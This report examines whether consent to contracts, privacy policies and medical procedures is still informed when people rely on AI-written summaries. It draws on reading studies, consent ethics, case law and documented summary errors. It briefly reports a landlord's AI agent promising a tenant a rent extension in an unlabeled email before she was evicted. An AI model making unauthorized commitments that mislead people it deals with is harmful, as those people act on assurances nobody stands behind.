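# Is consent still informed when an AI summarizes the terms?

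## What is informed consent, and where does an AI summary enter it?

Informed consent is agreement by a person who knows, in the respects that matter, what they are agreeing to. Doctors must obtain it before they operate, and researchers before they enroll someone in a trial. Data-protection law requires something similar before companies use personal data in certain ways, and contract law also rests on voluntary agreement, though it seldom uses the phrase "informed consent". The details are usually in a long contract, privacy policy or consent form. People increasingly read a summary written by a language model instead. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. This report calls the AI system that writes the summary the "summarizer" and the full document the "source document".

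In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher describe a hypothetical tablet buyer who reads a summary of the license. A real language model from around 2022, the era of OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote the summary. One clause of the license makes California law govern the agreement, excludes a United Nations convention on international sales, gives consumers based in the United Kingdom the law of the place where they live, and keeps the rest of the license in force if a court strikes down part of it. The buyer clicks once and learns that California law applies, or UK law for someone who lives there. A second click, on the word "severability", shows the part about courts. The buyer agrees without being told about the UN convention.

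The missing convention probably doesn't matter to this buyer, because it does not normally cover goods bought for personal use. A small firm importing two hundred tablets would have more reason to care. A material term is a term or risk that could reasonably change a person's decision to agree, so the same line can be material to one reader and irrelevant to another.

### Three kinds of agreement

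Assent to a contract requires the least information. Courts look for an outward sign of agreement, such as a signature or a click, and for a fair opportunity to see the terms. Under a rule called the duty to read, the terms normally bind a person who signs, even if they have not read them. The name is slightly misleading, since nobody can sue a person for failing to read. In the United States, the rule holds even for language that the signer cannot fully understand, and companies have no matching duty to write readable contracts, as *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* points out.

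The standard for consent to data processing is higher than that, though how much higher depends on the country. The US model is "notice and choice", in which companies disclose their data practices and users decide whether to accept. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) notes that this model assumes users receive, read and understand the disclosures. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter on paper, requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. But it also allows companies to rely on legal grounds other than consent, so a European who clicks past a privacy policy has often not consented to anything in the GDPR's sense.

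Consent to treatment or research has the strictest requirements. A clinician has to explain the procedure, its main risks and the alternatives, and answer questions. A researcher must also make clear that taking part is optional and that the participant can leave. The signed form is evidence that this exchange took place, but it is poor evidence if the patient did not know what the operation involved.

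Three terms from medical ethics are also useful for contracts and data. Disclosure means that the other side has made the relevant information available. Understanding means that the person has grasped it. Voluntariness means that the person agrees without coercion or manipulation and could realistically refuse. Contract law mostly requires only disclosure, while medical consent also depends on understanding, though how much is enough has long been disputed. An AI summary mainly affects disclosure and understanding. It can improve understanding, but it can also reduce the information that effectively reaches the person. It does little for voluntariness. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms often leave users with only simplified options such as "accept all" or "agree", and a clearer account of the terms doesn't give them more options.

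### How many people read the terms

Survey results vary widely on how many people read what they agree to. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey, cited in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, found that 56% of American adults frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22% do so sometimes. Docusign, an electronic-signature company that now shows signers AI summaries, reports that only 2% of signers skip or skim their agreements. Some of the gap may come from the type of document, since people read a lease sent for signature more carefully than a website's privacy policy. But people also report their own reading inaccurately, so studies that observe their behavior are better evidence.

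In the best-known study of whether people read online terms, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Given a "quick join" button that let them skip the privacy policy, 74% used it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and the median was 14 seconds, enough to read about sixty words at a normal speed. The researchers had planted clauses under which NameDrop would share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and would take the user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

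Students are easy to catch accepting terms they haven't read, so the same researchers repeated the fake-website experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who tend to report more careful habits. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to hand over a kidney or other "redundant organ". The setting still weakens the result somewhat. The instructions described the sign-up as a pre-launch review and told participants that they could delete the account afterwards, so some may have reasonably concluded that nothing was at stake.

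Browsing logs avoid that problem. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the license agreement. Most of those read only a small portion. The logs come from 2007 and include shoppers who did not mean to buy, so the exact rate is weak evidence about 2026. The researchers were testing the "informed minority" hypothesis, which holds that a few careful readers are enough to keep sellers honest because sellers need their business. A minority this small is unlikely to have that effect. The researchers also concluded that the obstacle was the work of reading and comprehending the license, rather than the effort of finding it, which took one click. An AI summarizer is meant to do that work for the reader.

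How much work would it be? McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated it with a simple product:

T = p × R × n

Here p is the number of internet users, R the average time to read one policy, and n the number of different sites a user visits in a year. They estimated R at about 10 minutes, using the policies of 75 popular websites and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* gives n as 1,462, which works out to 244 hours a year per person, or 40 minutes a day. (*TOSense*, by Chen, Ali and colleagues (2025), attributes a lower figure of 201 hours to the same paper.) In *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, Tkacik (2017) quotes Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, as saying that even she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.

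The estimate measures how long reading would take and doesn't directly measure how many people read. It also dates from 2008, and policies have since grown. *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs* (2024) cites a longitudinal analysis in which policies grew by around 25% worldwide after the GDPR. If nothing else changed, that growth would raise the 2008 figure to about 305 hours.

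People may be willing to read something short that is already in front of them. In a 2013 experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of 64 participants ticked a consent box without opening the linked policy. Other participants saw the full 451-word policy on the screen and spent close to a minute on it. That is about half the time a full reading would take, a much larger share than 14 seconds is for several thousand words.

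### Hard to read, or only long?

Many lawyers blame the way terms are written. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019) ran standard readability tests on the terms of the 500 most popular US websites that bind users at sign-up. The terms' average score was comparable to that of academic journal articles. According to the version of the abstract posted by Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, understanding the terms requires more than 14.5 years of education, while most American adults read at an eighth-grade level.

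Arbel (2024), in *The Readability of Contracts*, disputes both halves of that comparison. Arbel argues that the eighth-grade claim is an unsubstantiated myth and that the tests are also unreliable. Readability formulas, which rely on such things as sentence length, do not correlate well with one another when applied to a large collection of books. Using a composite of the existing measures, Arbel found that consumer contracts are about as readable as magazine articles and online news. This account of the method comes from *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, a sympathetic review by Hoffman, who commented on Arbel's drafts. The magazine comparison is probably weaker than the attack on the formulas, because it relies on the same measures that Arbel showed to be unreliable.

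Neither side denies that there is a lot of text, but they seem to disagree about whether it is growing. Arbel's data show consumer contracts and privacy policies staying the same length or becoming more concise, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% growth after the GDPR. If the problem is length, a summary that picks out the important terms should help a good deal, but if it is difficulty, the summarizer also has to explain those terms. *Read But Not Understood?*, a study of homeowners insurance, makes the same distinction between not reading and not understanding, and observes that the legal remedies for the two are often quite different.

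### How a summarizer shortens a document

A language model writes a summary the way it writes any other text. It receives the source document with an instruction such as "summarize this in plain English" and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the summary is complete. Training makes accurate continuations more likely, but the basic procedure doesn't check each sentence against a clause unless developers add a step for that. Without that step, a model that has processed thousands of ordinary leases may give the usual term even when the lease it is summarizing has an unusual one.

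A summary also has to leave things out. The NameDrop policies in the 2022 experiment were 7,727 and 4,741 words long, so a 250-word summary of both would be about 2% of their combined length. Some of the loss is harmless, because legal documents are repetitive and contain pages of definitions. But a summary that short must also omit some of the terms. Which ones it omits depends on the model's training, the instruction, and whatever the model can infer about the reader, which is often nothing.

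A summary can fail by stating something false or by omitting something in the source document. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source document supports everything in the summary. Coverage is the share of the document's relevant terms that the summary conveys, counted equally or weighted by importance. The tablet summary omitted the UN convention. It also made a small, easily missed false statement. The license gives the UK exception to consumers, but the summary extends it to anyone who lives in the UK, including a sole trader buying for work.

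A much larger error appears in an auto-generated study aid for Arbel's paper, posted on Arbel's website. It describes the paper as demonstrating a "readability crisis", with most contracts too hard for the average American adult to read, which is close to the reverse of the paper's argument. The study aid is fluent and moves in order from theory to methods to findings. Nothing in the text would alert a reader who had not seen the original to the error, although a label does tell readers to rely on the full paper. An omission is at least as hard to spot, because there is no wrong sentence to check.

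### Who supplies the summary

A counterparty's summary comes from the party who wants the agreement, such as a seller or the sponsor of a clinical trial. An intermediary's summary comes from a company between the two sides, such as Docusign. A user's own summary is obtained independently by the person agreeing, for example by pasting the contract into a chatbot.

People rely on statements from the other party's software. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina, received an email from her leasing office in November 2026 giving her more time to pay $4,000 in overdue rent. The landlord's AI agent had written the email, which was not labeled as AI-written. The landlord evicted her anyway, and she is now in court. The email granted an extension and did not summarize her lease, but a tenant who asks the same agent what the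 lease requires is in much the same position.

Users who paste the terms into a chatbot themselves get a summary free of the other party's influence, but doing so takes some effort and skill. Chen and colleagues built TOSense, a browser extension, partly to remove the need for copying and pasting. It collects a website's terms and answers questions about them by retrieving the passage most similar to the question, so it cannot invent a clause, though it can return the wrong one. With small, older language models, it scored at most 44.5% on the developers' automated test, which checked whether answers fell under the right topic. This result applies to lightweight tools in 2025 and is a poor guide to how a leading chatbot handles a pasted contract in 2026.

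### Compared with what?

Suppose a contract has ten material terms and an AI summary conveys seven of them correctly. Someone who would otherwise have read and understood the whole contract misses three terms by relying on the summary, while someone who would have clicked "agree" without looking learns seven. Much of the disagreement about AI summaries arises because critics have the first person in mind and enthusiasts have the second.

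A false statement in a summary can hurt both people who would have read the full terms and people who would have read nothing. A person who reads nothing knows it, and may hesitate over a large purchase for that reason. A person who reads in a summary that cancellation is free, when it costs $200, loses that caution. An omission can have a similar but milder effect if the reader thinks the summary is complete.

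Neither comparison suits every setting. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* cites earlier research finding that even privacy experts disagree about what policies mean, so full reading is a generous standard. Reading nothing fairly describes most website sign-ups, but a patient about to have surgery should have talked with a clinician, and a summary that replaces that conversation has to be at least as good. The few people who do open the license lose something if they read a summary instead, although Bakos and colleagues found that most of them read only a small part of it.

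## How much must a person understand for consent to count?

The usual definition of informed consent is demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent typically counts as sufficiently informed when a competent person receives full disclosure, understands all of it and agrees voluntarily. Few people meet this standard, even in medicine. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), cite a survey of US cancer patients in clinical trials in which 29% wrongly agreed that research had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Clinical research continued much as before. Either many people are in trials without having validly consented, or the definition is too demanding.

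Consent is "valid" when it gives someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting, such as putting a needle in their back. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can be unaware of and still give valid consent. Two examples show where they differ, each involving a summary that omits one important term found in the full document. In the medical example, a volunteer agrees to a lumbar puncture, in which a clinician draws fluid from the spine, after reading a summary that doesn't mention the risk of headache. Up to a third of patients get one, and it can be severe. In the contract example, a parent signs up with a daycare center after reading a summary that covers fees, opening hours and sick-day rules but leaves out a clause waiving the right to sue if careless staff injure the child.

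### Consent as authorization, consent as waiver

In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp developed the theory that most later writers argue with. In *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the theory, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) point out that people use the term "informed consent" in two ways. It can mean an autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes something with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. It can also mean whatever approval an institution's rules treat as effective, usually a signed form. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may be able to give an autonomous authorization that the rules don't recognize. An adult who signs without taking in the risks gives an approval that the rules treat as effective but that isn't an autonomous authorization.

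Substantial understanding is less than full understanding, and Beauchamp and Faden think requiring full understanding would make consent impossible to obtain. The patient needs to grasp only the material risks, however they learned of them. Beauchamp and Faden deny that disclosure is part of the meaning of informed consent, although they think many doctors equate the two. In a 1982 poll of US physicians, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant.

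Under this theory, a volunteer can learn everything from a chatbot, as long as the chatbot leaves out nothing material. A one-in-three chance of a bad headache is hard to call immaterial. If the volunteer doesn't know about it, the authorization is defective, whether the hospital's summarizer or the volunteer's own left it out. The hospital still has consent in the institutional sense because it has a signature.

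Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent waives ordinary norms, such as those against cutting, touching or injecting people. It waives only particular norms, for particular people and purposes. They also object to treating information as a substance that passes from doctor to patient. Informing someone is an act of communication, and it fails if the audience can't follow it or if it misleads them. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), reads them as saying that valid consent needs a meeting of minds, in which one side understands what the other had to disclose.

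On this account, consent clearly fails in the daycare example. The parent agreed to the care and the fees, but the right to sue is a separate protection, and a person can hardly waive it knowingly without knowing that the waiver exists. The parent also read a chatbot's summary instead of the contract the daycare center provided. If consent depends on communication between the two sides, the summary has to convey the contract accurately, and both sides may fail to notice when it doesn't.

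### Must a person understand everything they should be told?

The theories so far either tie disclosure and understanding together or drop disclosure altogether. Millum and Bromwich (2018) think that the two have different purposes and therefore different contents. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, they argue that a person needs to understand only three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The third covers the act itself but not its risks. A patient who agrees to a blood draw must know that someone will put a needle in their arm and remove blood.

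In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, Vincent agrees to a needle in his arm while picturing a thin hypodermic. The doctor uses a much wider biopsy needle, which Vincent never looked at, though the consent form describes it. Millum and Bromwich reject the idea that two people must picture the same thing to understand each other, since almost no conversation would pass that test. They hold that both people must instead understand the words as the context limits them, so "needle" includes medical needles and excludes gramophone needles. This seems to make Vincent's consent valid, even though he would have refused had he known the needle's size. It also means that a summary could mention a "needle" without describing it further, and the patient would still understand the act.

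Researchers must disclose more than participants must understand, and Millum and Bromwich defend this with a pair of cases. A researcher tests a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In one version, the researcher knows only of A and B, discloses both, and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the other, the researcher also knows of C but makes the same disclosure. The consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second, and understanding can't explain the difference because the participant has the same information in both. Millum and Bromwich argue instead that a person who withholds relevant information takes control of part of the other person's decision. Researchers must therefore disclose any information that they know, have reason to think is relevant, and judge that the participant would reasonably expect to hear.

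The lumbar headache is one of their own examples. Patients expect clinicians to mention common, non-trivial risks, so they take silence to mean that there are none. Hiding a risk is a form of control even when the clinician only wants to spare the patient worry. Explaining the risks in English to someone the researcher knows speaks only Spanish is also a form of control. A clinic that hands over a fluent one-page summary with a forty-page form therefore has a weak claim to valid consent if the headache appears only on page 31. Some companies have tried to disclose terms without customers reading them. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, reports that when AT&T added an arbitration clause to its contract, it tested the envelope, cover letter and contract to make sure that customers would not read the clause.

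An obvious objection is that three items are too few. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of an experimental brain implant. Billy knows little except that surgeons will open his skull. If the doctor explained everything properly, Billy's consent may well be valid, but Millum and Bromwich still think it would be wrong to enroll him, because professionals have a separate duty to help people decide well. That duty grows stronger as the stakes rise, so a summary that is good enough for a blood sample would not be enough for brain surgery.

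Dougherty argues that valid consent also requires a grasp of the major risks and alternatives, even when nobody is to blame for the ignorance. In one of his cases, a refugee lies trapped under a bombed shelter. A medic could move the refugee now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who can do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first. They share no language, so the medic gestures and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has hidden nothing and the refugee understands the act, but the thumbs-up does not seem to be enough for valid consent. The requirement does not cover minor side effects. The case is convincing for a 50% risk of paralysis, but it is weaker evidence about a headache that usually goes away.

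Dougherty does let people take responsibility for some of their own ignorance. Someone who skips terms of reasonable length can't complain later about not knowing them. But a person who reads a summary is trying to learn the terms, and hasn't chosen to be ignorant of one they don't know is missing. Dougherty also allows a person to accept a risk they can't fully grasp, as long as they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. This suggests that any short summary could easily be improved by roughly describing the risks it omits. A volunteer who reads "This leaves out several risks, including a common one that can be painful but usually passes" learns very little about spinal headaches, but their consent is better informed than if the summary hadn't mentioned the risk at all.

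### Assent to terms that nobody reads

Contract law has never required this much understanding. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the commercial code that US states use, conceded that people assent to the few terms they bargained over, which he called the "dickered" terms, and to the general type of deal, but not to individual boilerplate clauses. They also give "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, as long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undercut the dickered terms. Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, argue that this theory applies just as well to internet contracts, along with existing doctrines that let courts refuse to enforce unfair or unexpected terms.

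For Llewellyn, the omission from the daycare summary hardly matters, because the parent's assent never depended on knowing the clause. He asks instead whether the clause is indecent or deprives the parent of what they bargained for. Radin (2014), in *Of Priors and Disconnects*, uses daycare to show how hard that is to decide. A center that parents can't sue has less reason to be careful, so the waiver may lower the quality of the care the contract promises. Llewellyn was thinking of easier cases, such as an insurance policy that covers "burglary" and then defines the word so narrowly that most burglaries don't count.

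Radin's larger objection concerns the state's use of force to enforce contracts, which is usually justified on the grounds that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange. Radin doesn't demand consent to every clause, but thinks this justification is too weak for clauses that people don't know exist or that remove every practical remedy. Michelle Boardman, whose review of Radin's book prompted the article, replies that consumers do agree to the fine print, because they know it is there, know they haven't read it, and understand that it won't differ greatly from what they expect. Radin knows of no research showing that this is true across markets.

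An AI summary makes Boardman's argument harder to defend. A parent who reads nothing has only vague expectations of the fine print, which many clauses could fit, while a parent who has read a summary has a more definite idea of the contract, and that idea doesn't include the waiver. By Boardman's own test, the parent who read the summary may therefore have agreed to less of the fine print than the parent who read nothing.

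Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), also base their proposal on expectations. People learn about contracts from experience, friends and earlier purchases, so they often know roughly what an unread contract contains. New-car buyers, for example, know that the warranty will run out. The problem is "term optimism", when people expect better terms than they get. Ayres and Schwartz would require large sellers to survey their customers regularly. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would bind everyone, even if the seller buried it. A worse term would bind only if the seller put it in a standard "warning box". Sellers would have to put the terms that matter most to consumers at the top of the box and could not pad it with harmless ones.

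As a trial run, Ayres and Schwartz surveyed 242 Facebook users about the site's terms. Many terms met or beat expectations, but several were worse than a majority expected, including those on the privacy of "public" posts. They also explain why the market won't correct these misunderstandings by itself. Sellers have a reason to correct customers who think the terms are worse than they are, since that mistake loses sales, but they gain business when customers think the terms are better.

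Under this scheme, the daycare center would have to find out whether parents expect to be able to sue. If they do, the waiver goes in the box or is presumptively unenforceable. The same principle would change what many summaries emphasize. Parents are most likely to know the fees and opening hours already, so one line about the waiver would be more useful than a page about those terms. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on what the median customer expects. A parent whose child has a severe food allergy may care most about a clause on outside snacks that surprises nobody else.

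Radin would not be satisfied with the box, however well it worked. The possibility of a lawsuit protects every child at the center, so a parent who knowingly gives up the right to sue affects other families too. Ayres and Schwartz think it is premature to ban terms before anyone has shown that this narrower kind of disclosure fails. Better summaries can't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether parents should be able to consent to the clause at all.

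### Important to whom?

Doctors had to choose what to mention long before AI summarizers did, and courts have developed tests for judging their choices. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the case of Jerry Canterbury, who had back surgery at nineteen. His surgeon had not mentioned a risk of paralysis of about 1%. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after the operation and soon lost the use of his legs. The court asked whether a reasonable person, in what the doctor knew or should have known to be the patient's position, would be likely to attach significance to the risk. Many other courts at the time asked only what doctors customarily disclosed. A risk could be material under the *Canterbury* test even if the patient would have gone ahead with the treatment, but to win damages, a patient also had to show that a prudent person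 who knew of the risk would have refused.

The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and a small build, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small and partly because she expected women who heard about the risk to ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. The court adopted the reasonable-patient test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. It said that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and it warned doctors against overwhelming patients with technical detail.

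These tests bind doctors, not software, but they are a good guide to what a summary should contain. Frequency is a poor way to choose, because a summarizer instructed to list the most common side effects would include the lumbar headache and leave out Canterbury's paralysis. A single summary for everyone also can't satisfy the part of *Montgomery* that concerns the particular patient. Someone with chronic migraines may weigh a spinal headache very differently from the average volunteer. Millum and Bromwich suggest that researchers start with the facts that would reasonably matter to most people and then ask what else the participant wants to know. They would apply much the same approach to the key information that US research rules now require at the start of the consent process. Unlike a printed sheet, a chatbot can also ask such questions, but the answers may never reach the doctor.

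### Is a summarizer like a lawyer or a friend?

A homebuyer whose lawyer has read the contract and explained the main points seems to give valid consent without reading a page. If the buyer needs only true beliefs about the material terms, obtained from a reliable source, then an accurate AI summarizer should serve as well as the lawyer. On Dougherty's account of trust in medicine, a patient who believes a nurse's description of a biopsy can likewise validly consent on that basis.

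US courts rely on a similar idea, sometimes harshly. Blasie cites a 2008 case in which a federal court in Pennsylvania considered an auto junkyard's release form that the plaintiff could not read. The court reasoned that he or she could have asked someone who read English and Spanish to translate it, or asked whether the junkyard had a Spanish-speaking employee who could explain it. The court did not distinguish between an independent interpreter and an employee of the business that wanted the release, and the first objection to the analogy is based on that distinction.

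A lawyer owes the client loyalty, and a friend usually feels some. This loyalty matters most when something is left out. If a loyal lawyer has read the contract and doesn't mention a waiver, the client can reasonably infer that the contract contains nothing alarming. A reader can infer the same from an AI summary only if the AI would have mentioned a waiver had it found one. The AI has no duty of loyalty to the reader, and the company that runs it may have promised the reader nothing. The inference is weakest when the summary comes from the daycare center, which benefits from the waiver.

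Good advisers also learn about the person they advise, by asking if necessary. A lawyer who learns that a client's child has an allergy will look for the clause on snacks. Chatbots have weakened this objection to AI summaries, because users can describe their circumstances to them. But users have to know which circumstances matter, and someone who just pastes in a contract and types "summarize this" has described none.

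The remaining objection is that a chatbot can't itself be held accountable, whereas a client can sue a careless lawyer and a professional body can discipline one. This matters when something goes wrong, but it is less clear that it affects consent. People usually can't sue a friend for reading a lease badly, and few would say that consent based on the friend's advice is uninformed for that reason. Accountability is some evidence of reliability, because it gives an adviser a reason to be careful, but its absence would matter less if there were other evidence that a summarizer was reliable. Even a lawyer's mistake doesn't normally free the client from the contract, since the other party had nothing to do with it.

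### Does it matter who caused the mistake?

Suppose the parent would never have signed the daycare contract if they had known about the waiver. The parent's beliefs are the same whether the center's summary or the parent's own chatbot left it out. In an earlier article on sexual deception, *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argued that a lie invalidates consent if it conceals a "deal breaker", a feature to which the person's will is opposed, because someone who would refuse an act with that feature has not consented to it. This reasoning seems to apply whatever the source of the mistake, including an innocent misunderstanding or a chatbot's error that the other side knows nothing about.

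Bromwich and Millum replied in 2018 that this explanation has very implausible implications, although they agreed that the deception Dougherty described invalidates consent. They argued that Dougherty had conflated the requirements of disclosure and understanding. In their view, deception invalidates consent because the deceiver controls the other person's decision, which doesn't happen when nobody imposed the mistake. They later gave an example that is close to a chatbot's error. An acquaintance of a trial participant has read an unpublished study and knows about a risk that the researcher doesn't, but says nothing. Millum and Bromwich find it implausible that this silence would invalidate the participant's consent to the trial.

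By their reasoning, the parent with a faulty chatbot has probably given the daycare center valid consent, provided that the center presented the clause clearly. The case is different if the center supplied the faulty summary itself. It can't excuse itself by saying that it used a summarizer and never checked the result. Millum and Bromwich say that researchers who are carelessly ignorant of a risk are not exercising control, since they know no more than the participant. But the center knows about the waiver, because it is in the center's own contract, and it chose the summary that parents would read instead. A later section covers the rules of misrepresentation, which determine whether the law would release the parent.

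Dougherty's 2020 article falls between these positions. On Dougherty's account, the recipient of consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to choose, and consent that results from a breach of that duty doesn't count. This makes the center's own omission worse than a stranger's. But Dougherty also points out that a third party's threat can invalidate consent, as when a patient signs a form at gunpoint. A doctor who sees the gun can't rely on the signature. Similarly, a company that knows a customer is badly mistaken about a major term can't rely on the customer's agreement, even if an unaffiliated chatbot caused the mistake.

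The center usually won't know what the parent's chatbot wrote, so it is hard to blame the center for treating a signature as consent. That would change if it learned, from complaints or its own tests, that popular chatbots regularly miss the waiver as currently worded. Millum and Bromwich argue that researchers risk taking control of a decision when they keep communicating in a way they know people don't understand, although better ways are available. A center could be criticized on the same grounds if it knew that chatbots were missing the waiver because of its wording and kept that wording.

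## What do AI summaries of contracts and privacy policies get wrong?

Many of the errors researchers have found in AI summaries of contracts are small changes to otherwise accurate sentences. Netflix's cancellation terms, for example, made payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". When OpenAI's GPT-4 simplified the clause in 2023, it left out those words and wrote that Netflix could not refund payments. Where the law requires some refunds, a subscriber who believed this could give up on money Netflix owed them.

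Arbel and Becher (2025) found this error in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, which tested whether language models could make consumer contracts readable without losing essential information. The chapter appeared in February 2025, but the models date from 2023. The clause-by-clause results come from an auto-generated study aid on Arbel's website and call for some caution, because the site's study aid for *The Readability of Contracts* nearly reverses that paper's argument. The study aid for this chapter is probably more reliable, since its main figures closely match the abstract of the chapter's June 2023 version.

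### What the 2023 models did to whole contracts

Arbel and Becher asked several models to shorten and simplify contracts from companies such as Netflix and Google without losing information. On average, the models cut the text to about 30% of its original length, which reduced the estimated reading time from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 6 minutes 6 seconds. Some models cut far more than others, even with similar instructions.

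Six minutes is still much longer than most people spend reading terms of service. The students in the NameDrop experiment spent 51 seconds on average, so a summary they might have finished would have to be far shorter. Arbel and Becher's results therefore show what a model leaves out even when it can write a long summary.

According to the 2023 abstract, the models also turned college-level text into text a fifth-grader could read. That seems to describe only the best performer, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, which lowered the reading level by 5.6 grades to 5.4. The average improvement across all models was 1.47 grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read. These scores come from the kind of readability formula that Arbel has criticized as unreliable.

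To look for omissions, the researchers listed 11 "traps" for unwary customers in Spotify's terms and checked whether ChatGPT's and Claude's summaries included them. Both models conveyed most of the traps, but their omissions differed, so a careful user could catch more by running a contract through two models. That wouldn't help with terms that both models tend to miss, and the results don't rule out such terms. The researchers judged the outputs themselves, and this part of the test covered only Spotify's terms.

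### Five kinds of error

AI can invent content that is not in the source document. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the privacy policy of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. The policy lists 18 types of personal data and then describes, in 19 paragraphs, what the IEEE does with personal data, often without connecting the two. When Dewri asked the model to connect them, it answered that the IEEE collects emergency contact details to keep people safe and coordinate help. This is a sensible guess, but the policy gives no purpose for those details. When Dewri asked only for purposes "explicitly stated" in the policy, the model marked emergency contact details as having none.

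When a summary drops an exception or qualifier, a limited statement becomes absolute, as in the Netflix clause. This also happened when GPT-4 simplified a Wall Street Journal clause that lets the publisher change its subscriber agreement. Under the original clause, changes take effect only if the publisher communicates them, but a reader of the simplified version could think that no notice was necessary. Dewri also asked GPT-4o whether the IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the GDPR. The model answered "Yes" and explained how to send the request, but didn't mention that the GDPR allows organizations to refuse in some cases, such as when they need the data for a legal claim. When Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question, the model described the exceptions.

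It is harder for a layperson to notice when a summary changes the legal meaning. The IEEE's policy lets people correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't mention whether they can opt out of data collection. Dewri got an answer from GPT-4o that they could, by using the unsubscribe link. In Arbel and Becher's tests, a model replaced "consequential damages" with "follow-on" damages. Consequential damages are compensation for the indirect results of a breach, such as lost profits, and courts have developed rules about them. "Follow-on" is easier to understand, but it isn't the term used in those rules. Summaries often have to either keep a technical term that the reader won't understand or replace it with a phrase that isn't quite right.

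A summary can also soften a clause without stating anything false. People who post reviews on Amazon promise that they own what they post and agree to cover Amazon's losses if a post leads to a claim. GPT-4 conveyed most of these obligations, but in such a casual tone that readers might not realize how serious they were. It also simplified Amazon's clause on lost deliveries, writing that items "are yours once we give them to the carrier for delivery". This is accurate and sounds like good news, but it doesn't make clear that the buyer bears the loss if the package never arrives.

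Finally, a summary can leave out a whole term. The Wall Street Journal's terms send most disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and bar customers from joining class actions. They also preserve a customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies, one of the few options that a subscriber with a small complaint still has. GPT-4's summary omitted that right. Its summary of Airbnb's privacy policy left out that Airbnb may receive a user's friend list from a linked social media account.

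These errors can make the terms look better or worse than they are. The Netflix and Wall Street Journal errors made customers' rights look weaker than they were. GPT-4o's answer about opting out made the IEEE's policy look more generous than it was, and GPT-4's version of the Airbnb policy suggested that users had more say over background checks than they did. Errors that make the terms look better are worse for consent, because they can lead a person to accept something they would have refused. Errors that make the terms look harsher are more likely to put someone off a good deal or stop them from using a right after they sign.

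Dewri's examples show that these errors occur, but not how often. They come from four questions about one policy, and Dewri chose them to illustrate a longer list of possible failures. They also involve answers to specific questions, which should be easier to get right than a summary of the whole document.

### Why do these errors happen?

One cause was that models in 2023 could take in only so much text at a time, so software often split a long contract into chunks and simplified each one separately. If section 4 allows a customer to cancel "except as provided in section 19", and section 19 is in another chunk, the model can't find out what the exception is. Definitions cause the same problem, because the clause that defines "service fee" may be thirty pages from the clause that imposes it. Arbel and Becher expected the flaws from chunking to be temporary.

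Newer models can take in far longer documents, but they still make these errors. The IEEE's policy is only 2,807 words long, and GPT-4o received all of it at once. Dewri suggests that the model's attention was uneven. Attention is the calculation by which a model gives more weight to some parts of a text than to others as it produces each word. In a complex document, a model can give too much weight to one section when several matter equally.

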